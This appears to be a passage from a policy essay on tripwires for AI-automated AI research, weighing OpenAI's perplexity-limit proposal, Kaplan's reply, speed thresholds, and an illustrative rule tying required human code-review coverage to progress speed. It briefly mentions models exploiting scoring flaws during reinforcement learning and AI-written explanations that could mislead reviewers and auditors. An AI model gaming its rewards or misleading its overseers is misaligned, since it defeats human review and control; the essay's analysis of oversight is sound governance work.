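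Researchers have also proposed conditions that are not tied to one company. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends minimum safeguards once AI agents significantly automate AI development or significantly accelerate it. Separating automation from acceleration is useful because a company can hand most of its research to agents without getting faster, a case that Anthropic excluded in July. One recommended safeguard, which bears directly on human review, is that developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as they automate that work. "Significantly" and "thoroughly" would both need numbers or a test before anyone could enforce these recommendations.

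Many researchers doubt that red lines would work. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were split on whether regulators should set red lines, but almost all favoured measures that make companies more transparent. One objection was that a red line concrete enough to enforce would not track the danger.

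This doubt reflects a trade-off between how easily a tripwire can be enforced and how closely it tracks the danger. A rule that no model may score above 90% on a benchmark is easy to enforce, but the score may have little to do with how dangerous the model is. A ban on models that set off runaway self-improvement would address the danger directly, but nobody can tell in advance when a model is about to do so. Anthropic's factor of two falls between these extremes, and the company has struggled with both problems, revising the definition to fit the danger and then relying on forecasts to apply it.

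Published figures help only if someone responds to them, and without an agreed limit each reader can decide that the latest figure is still acceptable. But transparency has to come first, because no outsider can enforce a limit on a number that the company keeps secret.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits that every leading AI company would share. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that the companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

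Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set the lowest perplexity allowed.

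Perplexity is attractive as a tripwire because it is a single number that a company can calculate during training, before the model has written any research code. Evaluators with access to the model could use text written after its training data ends, which the model is unlikely to have seen. Unlike a benchmark, perplexity has no maximum score for models to reach, though there is a limit to how predictable any text can be.

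On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

After a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further by trial and error, which gives it much of its skill as an agent. A company that had reached a limit on perplexity could use its computing power for this later stage instead of improving text prediction. The model would then do far more research while its perplexity stayed the same or even got worse. Models also learn to exploit flaws in their scoring during this kind of training, so a limit that led companies to do more of it could make the problem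 worse as well as fail to detect it.

The companies would also have to agree on how to measure perplexity and which passages to use. If one company's tokens are twice as long as another's, its model makes half as many predictions for the same passage, so two models that predict the passage equally well could have perplexities of 64 and 8. Measuring per character solves this. Choosing the passages is harder, because a model can be excellent at predicting computer code and ordinary at predicting novels.

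Kaplan's case against using perplexity as the only measure seems strong. It is weaker against using perplexity as one of several, since a company that had to report text prediction, agent performance and computing power would find it harder to hide progress in an area nobody measured. Neither approach would show whether people had checked the research behind the model.

### Speed and whether people keep up

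Every company threshold described so far has that gap. The thresholds concern how fast AI improves or what it can do, and none sets a level for how much of the work people review or understand. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as quoted by Zinner, that parts of its work "may become difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". The company could meet its speed threshold before or after this happens, or without it ever happening.

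There are still good reasons to set the threshold on speed. Fast progress makes every other problem more urgent, including the misuse of models by outsiders, which has nothing to do with code review. If progress is slow, a company that discovers a lapse in its oversight has time to repair the damage before it carries over to the next model. Speed is also easier to estimate from outside, because a company has to release products eventually but never has to reveal who read its code. A threshold on review would be open to the same manipulation that makes coverage figures unreliable. A company could meet it by redefining what counts as a review, whereas users can at least test whether capabilities have improved.

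The argument against using speed as a tripwire is that review can keep up when research speeds up a lot and fail when it speeds up only a little. One hypothetical company progresses 2.2 times as fast as before, but its staff read every risky change and pass their audits, because they put much of the time that AI saved into review. Another progresses only 1.2 times as fast because it is short of chips, yet its reviewers open only a sixth of the changes and can't explain their own training code. A speed threshold of 2 would trip only at the first company, even though the second is the one with inadequate review.

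Amdahl's law shows that the pace of progress is only loosely connected to how a company reviews its work. Under Greenblatt's assumptions, doubling progress takes a labour uplift of about 5.3. A team that used to spend a tenth of its time on review could reach that without reviewing anything less carefully, but a team that used to spend a quarter of its time on review would have to speed it up or cut it back. So a doubled pace is a reason to ask how a company reviews its work, but it doesn't show whether review has changed.

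The speed thresholds are defensible for self-reinforcing acceleration, the danger they were written for, but they are poor tripwires for the loss of human understanding, which could come earlier and be harder to notice. Anthropic may be moving toward addressing that loss. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports from the 2 November filing that the company has no plan to let Claude design and build its successors entirely by itself without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. The company is also considering a policy change to preserve human control. To turn this position into a tripwire, Anthropic would need to replace "substantial" with a number.

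### A rule that combines speed and review

One way to use both kinds of indicator is to let the speed of progress determine how much review a company must demonstrate. The values below are invented. Coverage is the share of risky changes that a person has read for the full intended time. An outside group audits 17 randomly chosen contributions each quarter.

| Estimated progress speedup | Minimum coverage of risky changes | Failed audits allowed |
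|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 80% | 3 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 90% | 2 |
| Above 2 | 98% | 1 |

A company that misses either standard must stop merging changes to its training code until the outside group confirms that it meets both again. To avoid waiting for certainty, the company moves to the strictest row once the chance of a speedup above 2 reaches 25%. An estimate of 1.9 with METR's interval would be enough to trigger this move.

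The workload is within reason. If a tenth of the 17,000 changes Anthropic merged on a typical day in early September were risky, reading each risky one for 12 minutes would take about 43 full-time reviewers.

Allowing fewer failed audits catches more serious cases but causes more needless stops. If staff fail to understand 25% of contributions, the tripwire triggers in 95% of quarters when one failed audit is allowed and in 65% when three are allowed. If they fail to understand only 5% of contributions, the stricter limit still triggers it in 21% of quarters, and the looser limit in fewer than 1%. The stricter limit is easier to justify when progress is fast.

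Stopping work only if progress is fast and review is poor weakens the rule, though it sounds more reasonable to the company. Suppose that each test detects 60% of dangerous situations and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe ones, independently of the other. Requiring both alarms catches 36% of the dangerous situations. Acting on either catches 84%, but gives false alarms in 19% of the safe ones. Requiring both also lets a company avoid stopping work by improving only the number that is easier to manipulate.

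The combined rule could still fail, and the definition of a risky change is an obvious weak point. If a company has 1,000 risky changes and staff read 600, coverage is 60%. If its classifier then relabels 350 of the unread changes as routine, coverage rises to 92% even though staff have read no more of them. The outside group would have to control the classifier, or at least test a random sample of the changes it labels routine.

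Errors in the speed estimate could relax the standards just as the company's models become harder to follow. As models saturate the benchmarks behind a capabilities index, the index may understate progress, which would move the company into a more lenient row. The rule could prevent this by letting the standards tighten automatically but loosen only with the outside group's consent.

The coverage and audit results could also both be misleading for the same reason. If reviewers and auditors rely on explanations from the same AI model, and an explanation is misleading, a reviewer can spend the full time reading, describe the change confidently and still be wrong, and the auditor can pass the review. Planting known errors in the work would test for this, because the organisers would know the right answer without asking a model.

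The stop is the hardest part of the rule to make credible. Merging nothing to the training code for a month would set a leading company back a great deal, and as long as the rule is voluntary, the company can amend it to avoid that setback. Anthropic says it has not committed to its own industry-wide recommendations because a company that pauses alone may let less careful ones set the pace. The same reasoning would apply when this rule was triggered, unless a law or an agreement also bound competitors.
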